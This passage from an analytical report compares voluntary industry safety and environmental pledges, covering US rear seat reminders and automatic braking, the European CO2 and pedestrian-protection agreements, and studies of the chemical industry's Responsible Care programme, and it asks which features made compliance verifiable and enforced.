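The Alliance presented the list as complete for vehicles built between September 2023 and August 2024, yet it includes no models from Volvo, Porsche, Jaguar, Land Rover or Maserati. These companies had not broken the pledge, because the production year it covered was only beginning. But if the list was right, they still had nearly all of the work to do and one year left.

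### Did the companies meet the 2025 deadline?

The last permitted production year ended in August 2025. A year later, an Alliance spokesman told Butso that the technology was "now ubiquitous across the vehicle fleet". This is plausible if he meant new vehicles, given the progress by 2024 and how quickly the slow companies moved on automatic braking. He cannot have meant all vehicles on American roads, since most are older than the pledge's deadline. The statement doesn't establish that every company reached 95%, and the Alliance gave Butso no percentage for the industry or any company.

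The industry's descriptions of the target have also varied. In 2019 the associations promised reminders in "essentially all cars and trucks", according to PR Newswire's *Helping to combat child heatstroke*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022) described the goal as most new cars by 2025, and its 2023 release used the same wording. By 2024 the industry described the goal as all new vehicles. A company with reminders on 80% of its cars would meet the 2022 description but not the 2019 pledge.

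### Reminding drivers and detecting children

Safety groups raised their main objection on the day of the announcement. The Japan Times (2019) reported one advocate's complaint that the pledge did not go far enough, and Consumer Reports' *Auto industry agrees to put rear seat reminder systems* noted that the pledge did not include technology that monitors the car for a child. One group quoted by the Associated Press argued that an effective system had to detect an occupant, "not just infer that there might be one".

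Part of the case for this is that drivers may stop paying attention to an alarm they hear every day, and a door-logic reminder sounds after trips with groceries as well as trips with a child. Amber Rollins, who directs the advocacy group Kids and Car Safety, told Butso that the group had documented 15 deaths of babies in cars with door logic.

Those deaths show that the reminder can fail, but not how often it works, because no one counts the parents who hear the alert and turn round. National totals don't show whether reminders prevent deaths either. NHTSA recorded 53 deaths in 2018 and 29 in 2023, but the number varies widely from year to year, and most cars on the road in 2023 were too old to have a reminder.

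Sensors also have problems. In preliminary results from its radar study, NHTSA found that the devices differed in behaviour and reliability. Genesis and Toyota models failed to alert anyone to a CPR dummy left in the car to represent a child. The radar detects breathing, so the test may have been harder than a real case if the dummy did not imitate it. Still, a company could reasonably have said in 2019 that reminders were ready for every car and sensors were not. That argument has weakened as more companies have begun selling sensors.

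### The federal rule that has not arrived

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress told NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2023 requiring rear seat alerts. By August 2026 the agency had not issued it. Kids and Car Safety counts 95 hot-car deaths since the deadline.

Rollins called the pledge an "obvious attempt to avoid a regulation", and other advocates told Butso that NHTSA had used it as an excuse to stall. The pledge's text partly supports Rollins's charge, because it lets a company withdraw if any authority adopts a final rule that differs from the pledge. John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, also celebrated the 2024 figures by saying the progress "didn't require a rule or a mandate from regulators". This fits the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which modest voluntary programmes made officials less inclined to seek stricter rules.

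It is harder to show that the pledge caused the delay. Congress ordered the rule two years after the pledge, so the pledge did not stop legislators from acting. To explain the delay, NHTSA cites the studies it had to carry out, including one that found that add-on devices sold to parents sometimes missed a child or raised a false alarm. The pledge may have had more influence on what a rule would contain. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports told Butso that the law was a "pared-down version" of an earlier bill and might let NHTSA accept door logic. If it did, the rule would require roughly what most companies already install, and make it enforceable.

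Carmakers were right that a pledge would be faster than regulation. In 2019 they said a rule would take four to eight years, and nearly seven years later there was none. Buyers got a basic reminder years before any rule could have required one. The pledge may also have kept them from getting a better system, but only if NHTSA would have required sensors without it, and the agency's own test results make that uncertain.

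### What an outsider could learn about each pledge

Anyone can check whether one car meets the reminder pledge by opening a rear door, driving round the block, switching off the engine and waiting for the alert. Checking the height of a truck's front structure requires measuring equipment, and checking head protection requires a crash test, though IIHS was already developing that test for its own consumer ratings.

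It is harder to check a whole company's compliance. The 2003 pledge ended with an announcement of 100%, but that figure depended on exclusions the companies decided for themselves. Public reporting on reminders has centred on individual models. Outsiders could learn more about the braking pledge because each company filed its percentages in a public docket.

The industry knew how to report production shares long before 2019. In July 2006, 19 carmakers promised that drivers would have to press the brake before shifting an automatic car out of park, so that a child playing with the lever could not set the car rolling. *Reducing the Risk of Inadvertent Automatic Transmission Shift Selector Movement* (2006) required each company to publish each year the percentage of its production that complied, and to confirm to NHTSA which models did. The signatories disclosed that about 80% of model year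 2006 vehicles already complied, so readers could see that the promise concerned the remaining fifth of the market. They forecast that more than 98% would comply by model year 2009.

Greenwell knew which models complied with the 2003 pledge and from what year, and that was enough to test the pledge's effect. A similar study of reminders could use the Alliance's list, which gives model years for most entries. But Greenwell had 2,642 deaths to analyze, from one selection of trucks. Heatstroke kills about 37 children a year across all American cars, so even with perfect records the study would take many years to give a clear answer.

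## Two European pledges that gave way to law: carbon dioxide and pedestrian protection

European carmakers made two joint promises to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and laws replaced both. In 1998, they promised to cut the carbon dioxide (CO2) that new cars emit. This was an environmental pledge, but it is a useful comparison with the safety pledges because governments measured the results precisely, the Commission published them, and the carmakers missed the target. In 2001, they promised to make car fronts that would do less harm to pedestrians. The EU wrote that promise into law before its first crash-test deadline, so nobody found out whether the companies would have kept it voluntarily.

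### What the carmakers promised in 1998

In 1996 EU governments agreed that new cars should emit an average of 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The average in 1995 was 186 grams. The Commission hoped to close the gap with taxes, fuel economy labels and an agreement with the industry. The European Parliament wanted legal limits instead of an agreement. On 29 June 1998 the Commission told Parliament that it would consider a law if the talks failed, and four weeks later the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) submitted its commitment.

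ACEA promised that the new cars its members sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 g/km of carbon dioxide by 2008, a cut of 25%. The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) put this at about 70% of the reduction the EU wanted, or 46 of 66 g/km. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers' associations, JAMA and KAMA, made the same promise in 1999 with a deadline of 2009. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on the agreements, the three associations' members sold about 90% of the cars in the EU.

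The target applied to each association as a whole. ACEA's 11 carmaking members agreed only "to make every endeavour to contribute", and none had an assigned share. In return for its pledge, ACEA expected no new rules on fuel consumption or CO2 as long as it kept the pledge.

ACEA also firmly promised that some members would sell a model emitting 120 g/km or less by 2000. It estimated that the average car would emit 165 to 170 g/km in 2003, but said this was not "a commitment of any sort". The Commission still planned to review the whole agreement and consider a law if ACEA missed that range.

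### How the Commission counted

From 2000, an EU decision required national authorities, which register every new car, to send the Commission the official CO2 figures for those registrations, so the monitoring did not depend on the carmakers' own counts. The Commission then calculated averages by country, fuel and association. It had agreed not to mention individual companies' results in its reports, "to avoid competition being distorted". Under the American braking pledge, each firm counted its own vehicles but reported the results under its own name.

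The monitoring system had some flaws. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) describes correcting several countries' data by hand, and Bulgaria sent no data for 2008. The reports were supposed to be annual, but the Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from cars in the EU* (2009) covered 2005, 2006 and 2007 together, so for a while the published data were well out of date.

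The EU changed the laboratory test procedure after the associations made their pledges, so the Commission lowered each association's result by 0.7% to make it comparable with the original test. ACEA's cars, for example, measured 153.4 g/km in 2008, which was corrected to 152.3 (153.4 × 0.993). The Commission dropped the correction from its monitoring reports once a law had replaced the pledges, so two sets of figures are in circulation. They differ by about one gram, which does not change whether any association met its pledge.

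### How far emissions fell

Across the EU, the average new car emitted 172.2 g/km in 2000, 163.4 in 2004, 158.7 in 2007 and 153.5 in 2008, all without the correction. The corrected results for each association come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010):

| Association | 2000 | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | Promised |
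|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEA | 169.2 | 162.5 | 160.7 | 159.7 | 157.0 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 140 by 2008 |
| JAMA | 179.6 | 172.0 | 169.7 | 161.4 | 159.5 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 140 by 2009 |
| KAMA | 184.2 | 178.7 | 167.5 | 164.3 | 161.1 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 140 by 2009 |

All three missed their pledged targets. ACEA made a little under three quarters of the promised cut and was 12 g/km over its target in the target year. A year later it was still 5 g/km over. The Japanese and Korean companies came much closer, missing by 2.6 and 1.8 g/km. They had also started from higher emissions, about 196 g/km in 1995, judging by the percentage reductions that DieselNet gives.

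All three associations had been on course by the only interim measure available. In 2003, ACEA did better than its estimated range and JAMA was inside its own wider range of 165 to 175 grams. KAMA was inside its range in 2004. But the ranges were too easy. A straight line from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 passes through about 158 in 2003, so ACEA was already some 5 grams behind a steady pace when it beat its estimate. It had said in 1998 that progress would start slowly and then speed up. Instead, its average fell by less than 3 grams between 2003 and 2006, which left nearly 20 grams to cut in the last two years. The Commission had planned to move to a law if the industry missed its ranges in 2003, but no miss occurred that year.

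### Why the carmakers missed

A collective target gives each company a weak reason to act. Suppose an association has ten members of equal size, and one of them spends heavily to cut its own cars' emissions by 10 g/km. The association's average falls by only 1 g/km. The other nine share the credit, and the official report doesn't identify which companies made cuts and which did nothing. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) eventually filled this gap. Its *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), published after the deadline had passed, was its fourth annual report on the major carmakers' progress.

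Cars were also getting heavier and faster. The European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) found that new cars became "significantly bigger and more powerful" between 1995 and 2004, while their prices rose by less than inflation. Better technology had delivered most of the fall in emissions, but buyers' choice of larger, faster cars offset part of the gain. For example, the average power of a new diesel car rose from 81 to 89 kilowatts between 2002 and 2006, while its emissions barely fell, from 158.1 to 157.9 g/km.

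Diesel's share of new cars rose from 31% in 2000 to 52% in 2007, which lowered average emissions slightly. Diesels emitted 17 grams less than petrol cars in 2000 and 5 grams less in 2007, so the switch accounts for about 1 to 4 grams of the total fall of 13.5 grams.

ACEA also faced no penalty. The worst that could happen was a law, which would take years to come into effect. The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would propose one, Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in April 2009, and companies could not owe money under it until 2012.

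ACEA had given its own reasons in advance, in the text of the commitment. The cuts depended on low-sulphur fuel, which the new engines' exhaust systems needed, on direct-injection engines spreading freely through the market, and on foreign rivals making equivalent efforts. ACEA also wanted to preserve "the diversity of the product offerings", which in practice meant that its members would keep selling large cars to people who wanted them.

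These are reasonable conditions, and the Commission accepted in 1998 that some lay outside the industry's control, but it saw no reason to expect any to go unmet. The industry also had a poor case for blaming governments that didn't tax high-emission cars. The Commission called the use of such taxes disappointing, but according to its 1998 assessment, ACEA had assumed it could reach 140 g/km without new ones. Carmakers also had some influence over what buyers wanted, and in 2007 the Commission invited them to sign an advertising code so that they would sell cars less on performance.

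The Commission's 2007 review concluded that "the voluntary agreement did not succeed". EUbusiness summarised the same review as saying that the voluntary approach had brought a solid reduction in emissions, but a smaller one than hoped. Both descriptions are fair. Böhringer and Frondel suspect that industries promise little more than they already plan to do, but the 140-gram target does not fit that suspicion very well. It is unknown how much of the reduction would have happened without the agreement.

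### What the law changed

The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), set an average of 130 g/km for new cars, with a further target of 95 g/km from 2020. Each manufacturer's own limit rose by a little under 5 g/km for every extra 100 kg in the average mass of the cars it sold. In 2009, for instance, Fiat's cars averaged 1,134 kg and Audi's 1,605 kg, so their limits would have been 119 and 141 g/km. The limits applied to 65% of a company's new cars in 2012, 75% in 2013, 80% in 2014 and all of them from 2015.

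A company that exceeds its limit pays for every car it registers. Through 2018 the charge per car was €5 for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A manufacturer that registered a million cars and was 4 grams over would have paid €140 a car, or €140 million. From 2019 every gram cost €95, so the same miss would have cost €380 million.

The law also ended the anonymity. The Commission has to keep a public register and publish a list every October with each manufacturer's limit and its actual average. When the European Commission (2010) reported on 2009, it compared the 20 largest manufacturers with the limits they would face under the new formula. A few of them show how much a single average had hidden:

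| Company | Average in 2009 (g/km) | Limit under the law | Still to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 131.7 | 126 | 5.7 |
| Peugeot | 133.6 | 126 | 7.6 |
| Fiat | 130.1 | 119 | 11.1 |
| Volkswagen | 150.7 | 131 | 19.7 |
| Daimler | 166.8 | 135 | 31.8 |

The law was stricter only in some ways. It gave carmakers until 2015 to bring their whole output to 130 g/km, although the EU had been aiming for 120 by 2012. Carmakers could pool their averages with others, claim up to 7 g/km for approved innovations that the test did not capture, and count each very low-emission car as 3.5 cars in the first two years. Small manufacturers could ask for their own limits.

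### Did the threat of fines speed things up?

Carbon dioxide emissions from new cars fell much faster once a law was on the way. The average fell by about 1.2% a year between 2000 and 2007, then by a record 3.3% in 2008 and another record 5.1% in 2009, when it reached 145.7 g/km. No company could be fined before 2012, so any effect the law had in 2008 and 2009 came from carmakers preparing for it.

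Carmakers were certainly preparing for the law. T&E says that Volkswagen, Ford, Renault and others began to sell special fuel-saving versions of their cars during 2008, partly because of the coming law and partly because of record oil prices and the CO2-based car taxes that several countries had introduced. The recession arrived in the second half of the year.

The average new car in 2008 had the same engine power as the year before and weighed only 6 kg less, which counts against the idea that emissions fell simply because people short of money bought smaller cars. National taxes may have played a part. Average carbon dioxide emissions from new cars fell that year by 13 grams per kilometre in Denmark and 14 in Finland, but by less than 2 in Italy, and a law that was coming for every country cannot explain differences that large.

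In 2009 the recession mattered more. The average weight of new cars fell by 36 kg, which the Commission attributed mainly to the crisis and to scrappage schemes, the subsidies several governments paid to people who replaced an old car. Both pushed buyers towards small models. The law probably contributed to the improvement in 2008 and contributed less in 2009, but the timing alone doesn't show how much.

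### Emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Every figure so far comes from a laboratory test, and a car can emit more on the road than in the test. ACEA itself noted in the annex to its 1998 commitment that the EU's latest test procedure had raised official CO2 figures by an average of 9%, while real emissions had not changed. That increase was more than a third the size of the cut ACEA was promising.

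The official figure can also overstate progress. Suppose, to take invented percentages, that new cars emitted 10% more on the road than in the test in 1995, and 20% more in 2008. The official average fell by 17% between those years, from 186 to 153.5 g/km, but the road average would have fallen by only 10%, from about 205 to 184. A company could then meet its target in the official test while drivers saw little more than half of the promised saving.

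A legal limit does not remove this problem and may make it worse. If a company owes €95 per car for each gram measured in the laboratory and nothing for a gram emitted on the road, it will look for savings that show up in the test. Parliament and the member states saw this danger, and in the regulation they instructed the Commission to review the test by 2014 and propose changes so that it would reflect how much CO2 cars really emit. But the limits took effect in 2012 with the old test still in use, so for the first years a company could comply without its customers saving as much fuel as the test figures implied.

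Emissions per kilometre also leave out how far people drive. The Commission noted in 2007 that CO2 from road transport had risen by 26% between 1990 and 2004, because growth in traffic and car size had outweighed improvements in engines.

### A second pledge on the same model

In July 2001, while the CO2 results still looked respectable, the industry offered the Commission another commitment, this time on pedestrian protection. The British manufacturers' association, SMMT, urged politicians to accept it, and its *Europe backs ‘ambitious’ pedestrian protection measures* (2001) cited the progress on CO2 as a precedent.

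The new promise concerned the fronts of cars. Around 9,000 pedestrians and cyclists were dying on EU roads each year, most of them hit by a car's front, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent research and campaign group. Over 22 years, government laboratories and industry experts in the European Enhanced Vehicle-safety Committee (EEVC) had developed four tests, in which a machine fires a dummy's head or leg at the bumper and bonnet (hood). ETSC (2001) cited estimates that about 2,000 deaths and 18,000 serious injuries a year could be avoided if every car passed all four.

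The Commission had discussed a draft law as early as 1992 and promised one several times since. In November 2000 its officials were circulating a version that would have applied all four tests to new models by 2008. A month later the Commission decided to see what the industry would offer instead.

ACEA offered to act in two phases, as set out in the European Commission's *Pedestrian protection* (2001). New models would pass an easier set of tests from July 2005 and the EEVC's tests from 2010. Companies could replace the EEVC tests with other measures that protected people equally well, and the second phase was subject to a feasibility study. ACEA also promised to fit anti-lock brakes and daytime running lights to all new cars, and to stop fitting rigid bull bars, the metal frames mounted on the front of some off-road vehicles. The Japanese association, JAMA, adopted identical terms the same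 month, according to its *Japanese Auto Industry Commits to Improved Pedestrian Protection with the European Commission* (2001).

The eventual law took its tests from this commitment, so its text gives the exact limits:

| Test | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Lower leg hits bumper at 40 km/h | Knee bends no more than 21°; shin acceleration no more than 200 times gravity | No more than 15° and 150 times gravity |
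| Head hits bonnet | One 3.5 kg head at 35 km/h | A 2.5 kg child's head and a 4.8 kg adult's head, each at 40 km/h |
| Highest permitted head injury score | 1,000 on two thirds of the bonnet, 2,000 on the rest | 1,000 everywhere |
| Upper leg hits front edge of bonnet | Measured, but no car can fail | Force no more than 5 kilonewtons |

ETSC objected most strongly to the easier first phase. That phase cut the four tests to two that a car could fail, and replaced the separate adult and child test heads with one of medium weight. The medium head strikes with about 165 joules, slightly more than the 154 joules of the child's head in the second phase but little more than half of the adult's 296. ETSC also warned that dropping the upper-leg test might make cars worse, because a designer could stiffen the edge of the bonnet to help the car pass the lower-leg test. ETSC pointed to a Honda Civic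 already on sale that met over 70% of the pedestrian requirements used in European consumer ratings.

The British government accepted the weakness and backed the pledge anyway. A minister told Parliament that the first phase would deliver about 25% of the reduction in deaths expected from the full tests and 60% of the reduction in serious injuries (Hansard, 2001). By ETSC's figures, the first phase would save some 500 lives a year. The minister thought a negotiated deal was the quickest way to achieve these reductions.

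### The monitoring that was planned

As written, this pledge would have been subject to more outside scrutiny than most others by carmakers. Independent technical services would carry out all the compliance tests, and a Monitoring Committee run by the Commission would examine the results every year. Carmakers would sit on the committee, but if it could not agree, the Commission could report its own assessment to Parliament. Under the crash compatibility pledge in the United States, carmakers largely checked their own compliance.

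Even so, the Commission was split. Agence Europe's *Commission divided on approach to adopt to improve pedestrian safety* (2001) reported that most commissioners opposed the voluntary route. The Commission put off a decision until it had heard from the member states and Parliament. The member states' ministers backed the pledge unanimously, but Parliament did not.

### What Parliament objected to

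The European Parliament's transport committee approved its response by 46 votes to 4 in April 2002 and set out its complaints in the *Report on the Commission communication 'Pedestrian protection'* (2002). The committee was concerned that the first phase was too weak and doubted that the second would ever happen, since the terms "feasibility" and "equivalent measures" could each let the companies avoid it. It wanted consumer organisations on the Monitoring Committee, with a say in choosing the testers. It also asked what would happen if a new competitor entered the market without signing.

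Parliament also had a constitutional grievance. It had fought for years for an equal say over road safety law, and the Commission was now proposing to settle an important piece of that law in talks where Parliament had no role.

Opinion was more divided than that vote suggests. The legal affairs committee supported the pledge by 13 votes to 12 and the industry committee by 24 to 20, largely because they thought it would be faster and easier to update. The environment committee voted unanimously to reject it. The full Parliament compromised in June 2002 by asking for a short "framework" law that would set the aims and dates and leave technical details for later.

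Two of the smaller promises depended on parties that carmakers did not control. Carmakers could stop fitting bull bars, but accessory shops also sold them, so Parliament asked for a law that would cover both. Some southern countries banned daytime running lights, so the Commission advised carmakers not to introduce them yet.

### The pledge becomes a directive

The Commission decided in June 2002 to legislate. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) followed in February 2003, with requirements based on the industry's own commitment, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/102/EC* (2003) passed that November. Its timetable is remarkably close to the one the companies had offered:

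| | Industry pledge | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| First-phase tests, new models | July 2005 | October 2005 |
| First-phase tests, all new cars | 80% from July 2010, 90% from July 2011, 100% by end of 2012 | End of 2012 |
| Second-phase tests, new models | 2010 | September 2010 |
| Second-phase tests, all new cars | End of 2014 | September 2015 |
| If a model fails | The Commission would consider a law | No approval, so the maker cannot sell it |

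Supporters of the pledge had argued mainly that it would be quicker than legislation. The law reached new models three months later than the pledge would have, but it might have taken much longer without the pledge. The Commission already had tests and dates that the manufacturers had agreed to, so there was less to dispute, and the directive went from proposal to adoption in nine months. The American promise on side airbags helped NHTSA in the same way.

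Parliament's suspicion of the feasibility clause turned out to be only partly justified. The directive kept the clause, and the Commission hired the Transport Research Laboratory in Britain to do the study. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2007) reports that the laboratory found that not every type of car could pass the second-phase tests. Studies for the European and Japanese manufacturers reached the same conclusion. The manufacturers had an interest in that result, but the laboratory did not work for them. A bonnet has to crumple when a pedestrian's head hits it, and in many cars the engine and suspension leave too little space beneath it.

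The Commission therefore proposed in 2007 to lower the speed of the head tests to 35 km/h. It also proposed to record the results of the upper-leg test, which ETSC had fought to keep, without requiring cars to pass it. To compensate, all new cars would have to have brake assist, which adds force in emergency braking. The European Parliament and Council replaced the directive with a regulation in 2009.

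So the carmakers avoided the original second phase under the law, and they might well have avoided it under the pledge too, but the conditions differed. Under the directive, the Commission could propose replacing the tests only with measures that gave at least as much protection, and switching to something like brake assist needed Parliament's consent. Under the pledge, the Monitoring Committee, which included the carmakers, would have assessed whether the tests were feasible.

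## Which features made compliance verifiable, and which made firms comply

The European carbon dioxide pledge had the most independent monitoring of the five car pledges, and it is the only one with a documented failure. By 2006, as T&E later wrote, it was clear that carmakers would miss the 2008 target, but the agreement did not require any individual carmaker to speed up. The table compares the five pledges on eight features, with the outcome in the last row.

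| Feature | Automatic braking, 2016 | Crash compatibility, 2003 | Rear seat reminders, 2019 | European CO2, 1998 | European pedestrian protection, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable unit with a threshold | Yes: 95% of vehicles | Partly: 100% of "applicable" vehicles | Yes: 95% of vehicles | Yes: average of 140 g/km | Yes: all new models, then rising shares of all new cars |
| Test outsiders can repeat | Yes | Yes | Partly: anyone can listen for the alert, but there is no set procedure | Yes | Yes |
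| Fixed deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: the second phase depended on a feasibility study |
| Duties on each named firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: one average per association | Partly: associations promised, but each new model had to pass |
| Regular published reports | Yes, until a firm reached 95% | No | Partly: mostly counts of models | Yes, sometimes late | Planned |
| Compiler independent of the industry | Partly: NHTSA and IIHS published firms' own counts | No | No | Yes: governments and the Commission | Planned, with carmakers on the committee |
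| Outside access to the product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consequence for failing | Partly: ratings, a ranking by name, a possible law | Partly: a bill in Congress, then a proposed side-impact rule | Little: Congress ordered a rule, but none has arrived | Little: a possible law, years away | Yes: officials had already drafted a law |
| Did firms meet it? | Yes, as IIHS counted | Yes, according to the industry | Not known | No | A law replaced it first |

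### Evidence for outsiders and reasons for firms

A threshold, a repeatable test and a deadline define what counts as compliance. Outsiders can judge compliance using regular reports, compiled by an independent party, and access to the product. A pledge can have all six features and a company may still lose nothing by breaking it. To give a company a reason to comply, the pledge has to place a duty on that specific company, and someone has to be able to penalize failure through a lower rating, lost sales or a law.

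Some features both made compliance verifiable and pushed firms to comply. A deadline gives outsiders a date for checking compliance, and it probably also explains why four carmakers raised their share of vehicles with automatic braking by 24 to 26 percentage points in the last permitted year. Published reports put pressure on companies when they identify them by name. Consumer Reports could demand an explanation from Fiat Chrysler because the braking figures were published for each company. The Commission's emissions reports did not name companies, so they did not embarrass any particular one.

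The European agreement was also weak because the threat of a law behind it had an exception. Under the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), which gave the agreement its official form, the Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA failed or fell behind, unless the Commission was satisfied that ACEA could not be held accountable for the causes.

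Nobody outside the industry knew how the carmakers meant to divide the emissions cuts. *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement*, an analysis for investors by the World Resources Institute (WRI), compared bringing every company's average down to 140 g/km with cutting every company's average by the same percentage. If one hypothetical company averaged 220 g/km and another 160, reaching 140 would require cuts of 36% and 12.5%. If both cut by 25% instead, they would reach 165 and 120. WRI found that BMW and DaimlerChrysler would do better under equal percentages, and Fiat and Peugeot Citroën under equal averages. Each company could therefore favor an interpretation that required more of the others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes a more general form of the problem, in which the harm from an industry's failure to regulate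 itself often falls on the industry as a whole, so no single firm bears much of it.

By contrast, outsiders could not check the claim of 100% compliance with the crash compatibility pledge, because companies decided for themselves which vehicles to exclude. But a bill in Congress put pressure on the companies, and deaths in cars hit by SUVs later fell, which suggests that carmakers did change many front ends. Poor reporting left the public unsure what carmakers had done, but it does not show that they did little.

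Outsiders had fairly good evidence of whether companies were keeping the braking pledge, and companies had fairly good reasons to keep it. When the carmakers signed, a law looked likely. The Center for Auto Safety (2016) and its fellow petitioners wrote that a mandatory requirement had seemed "the logical and inevitable next step", and accused NHTSA of negotiating the pledge to avert it. The threat faded when the agency refused their petition in January 2017, but the incentive from car ratings remained, and the ratings had stricter criteria than the pledge. By 2023, according to IIHS, a car could be a Consumer Reports "Top Pick" only if it came standard with automatic braking that worked at highway speeds and detected pedestrians.

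### Were the kept promises just the cheap ones?

A simpler explanation, which needs few of these features, is that companies may keep promises that are cheap and already under way, and break expensive ones. The record fits this fairly well. Automatic braking was already spreading when the industry promised it, and Honda and General Motors had already done much of what the 2003 and 2019 pledges required. A 25% cut in carbon dioxide was much harder because it meant changing engines across the whole range while buyers were moving to bigger and faster cars.

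Differences in cost may also explain why the Japanese and Korean associations, which started with higher average emissions than ACEA, had lower ones by 2009. The eight features can't explain this, because all three associations had the same target, the same monitoring and the same distant threat.

Low cost doesn't explain when firms complied, though. If the industry's own list was right, five brands waited until the final year to deliver even the basic rear seat reminder, which was cheap to provide.

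Carmakers selling much the same cars as before cut their average CO2 emissions faster in 2008, when a law was on the way. ACEA's average fell by 2.8 g/km in the three years from 2003 to 2006. In 2008 alone it fell by 4.7 g/km, while the Japanese average fell by 5.8 and the Korean by 10.5, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). Oil prices and car taxes also contributed to the faster cuts.

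The braking pledge allows a closer comparison, within one company and one year. In 2023 General Motors fitted automatic braking to nearly all its light vehicles, for which the target left no leeway, but to hardly any of its Class 2b vehicles, for which it left plenty. Heavier vehicles may be harder to equip, but Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had managed it. The gap persisted even though IIHS had publicly reported three years earlier that none of General Motors' Class 2b vehicles had the system.

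The low cost of compliance probably explains which promises companies were willing to make, and most of the spread of automatic braking. It explains much less of the behaviour of the slowest companies, which acted when a deadline applied to them individually.

### What five cases cannot prove

Five pledges are too few to separate the effects of eight features. Only three of the pledges have a reported outcome, and for crash compatibility the report came from the industry itself. Many of the same companies signed several of the pledges, so they are not independent tests. All five concerned cars that anyone could buy, so the table can't show how much outside access matters, even though IIHS could not have tested any braking systems without it.

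Selection is a more serious problem, because companies sign pledges they find acceptable, and pledges an industry refused to make leave no compliance record to study.

Companies may also accept good monitoring because they already expect to comply. A carmaker that expects to reach 95% risks little by filing its figures in a public docket. Perhaps the braking pledge had yearly reports for this reason, in which case the reports contributed less to the companies' compliance than it appears.

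Any pledge can look successful if its target is low enough, and the braking pledge's test was easy. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, a 2007 article in the policy magazine *Resources*, describes a similar case in Britain, where industries widely complied with their Climate Change Agreements but went only modestly beyond business as usual.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

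To separate a programme's effect from what firms would have done anyway, researchers need to compare many firms, including some that never joined. They can do this in the American chemical industry. In 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care. All of the association's members had to adopt the programme, but other chemical companies did not have to.

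Members followed six codes with more than 100 management practices, none of which set a level of emissions. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

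King and Lenox could measure what happened only because plants had to report their toxic releases to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they belonged to the programme. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so those amounts counted equally. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

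Members polluted more than comparable firms and then improved more slowly, though the second finding is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that method relies only on firms that joined or left after 1990. They were more confident that members had not improved faster than non-members.

Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, which would have looked like a success for the programme without a comparison with non-members. The programme may still deserve some credit. After 1990, non-members began improving faster while members kept to their old pace, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to non-members. If so, comparing the two groups understates the programme's effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully,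 which would have made their emissions look higher at the start.

King and Lenox think firms with poor records joined Responsible Care partly to hide their performance, because outsiders could not tell them from other members. They propose that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice showed its assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the nuclear programme highly successful. It also had fewer members than Responsible Care and less competition between them, so the regulator may not explain all of the difference in results.

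From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, corrected for the fact that companies choose whether to join, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years, comparing the change in accidents at members' plants with the change elsewhere. They also found no statistically significant effect.

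Both studies could have missed a small effect, but they give little reason to expect that auditing alone will change what companies do. Part of the reason may be what the auditors checked. If a code requires a pollution programme rather than a specific level of pollution, an auditor can confirm that a plant complies without learning whether it has become cleaner.

The industry's current figures don't show whether the programme itself reduced emissions, because they include no comparison with non-members. The American Chemistry Council, the association's successor, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. It also reports a 39% fall in sulphur oxide emissions per unit of output, a measure that can fall while total emissions rise.

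### Reviews of many programmes

Studies of voluntary programmes other than Responsible Care have mostly been discouraging. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a 2003 review of case studies by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), concluded that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches is "often questionable" and their economic efficiency generally low. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of George Mason University studied more than 30,000 firms and found that participants in voluntary programmes did worse than non-participants, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). But dirtier firms may be more likely to join, as they were in the chemical industry, in which case participants could do worse even if the programmes did no harm.

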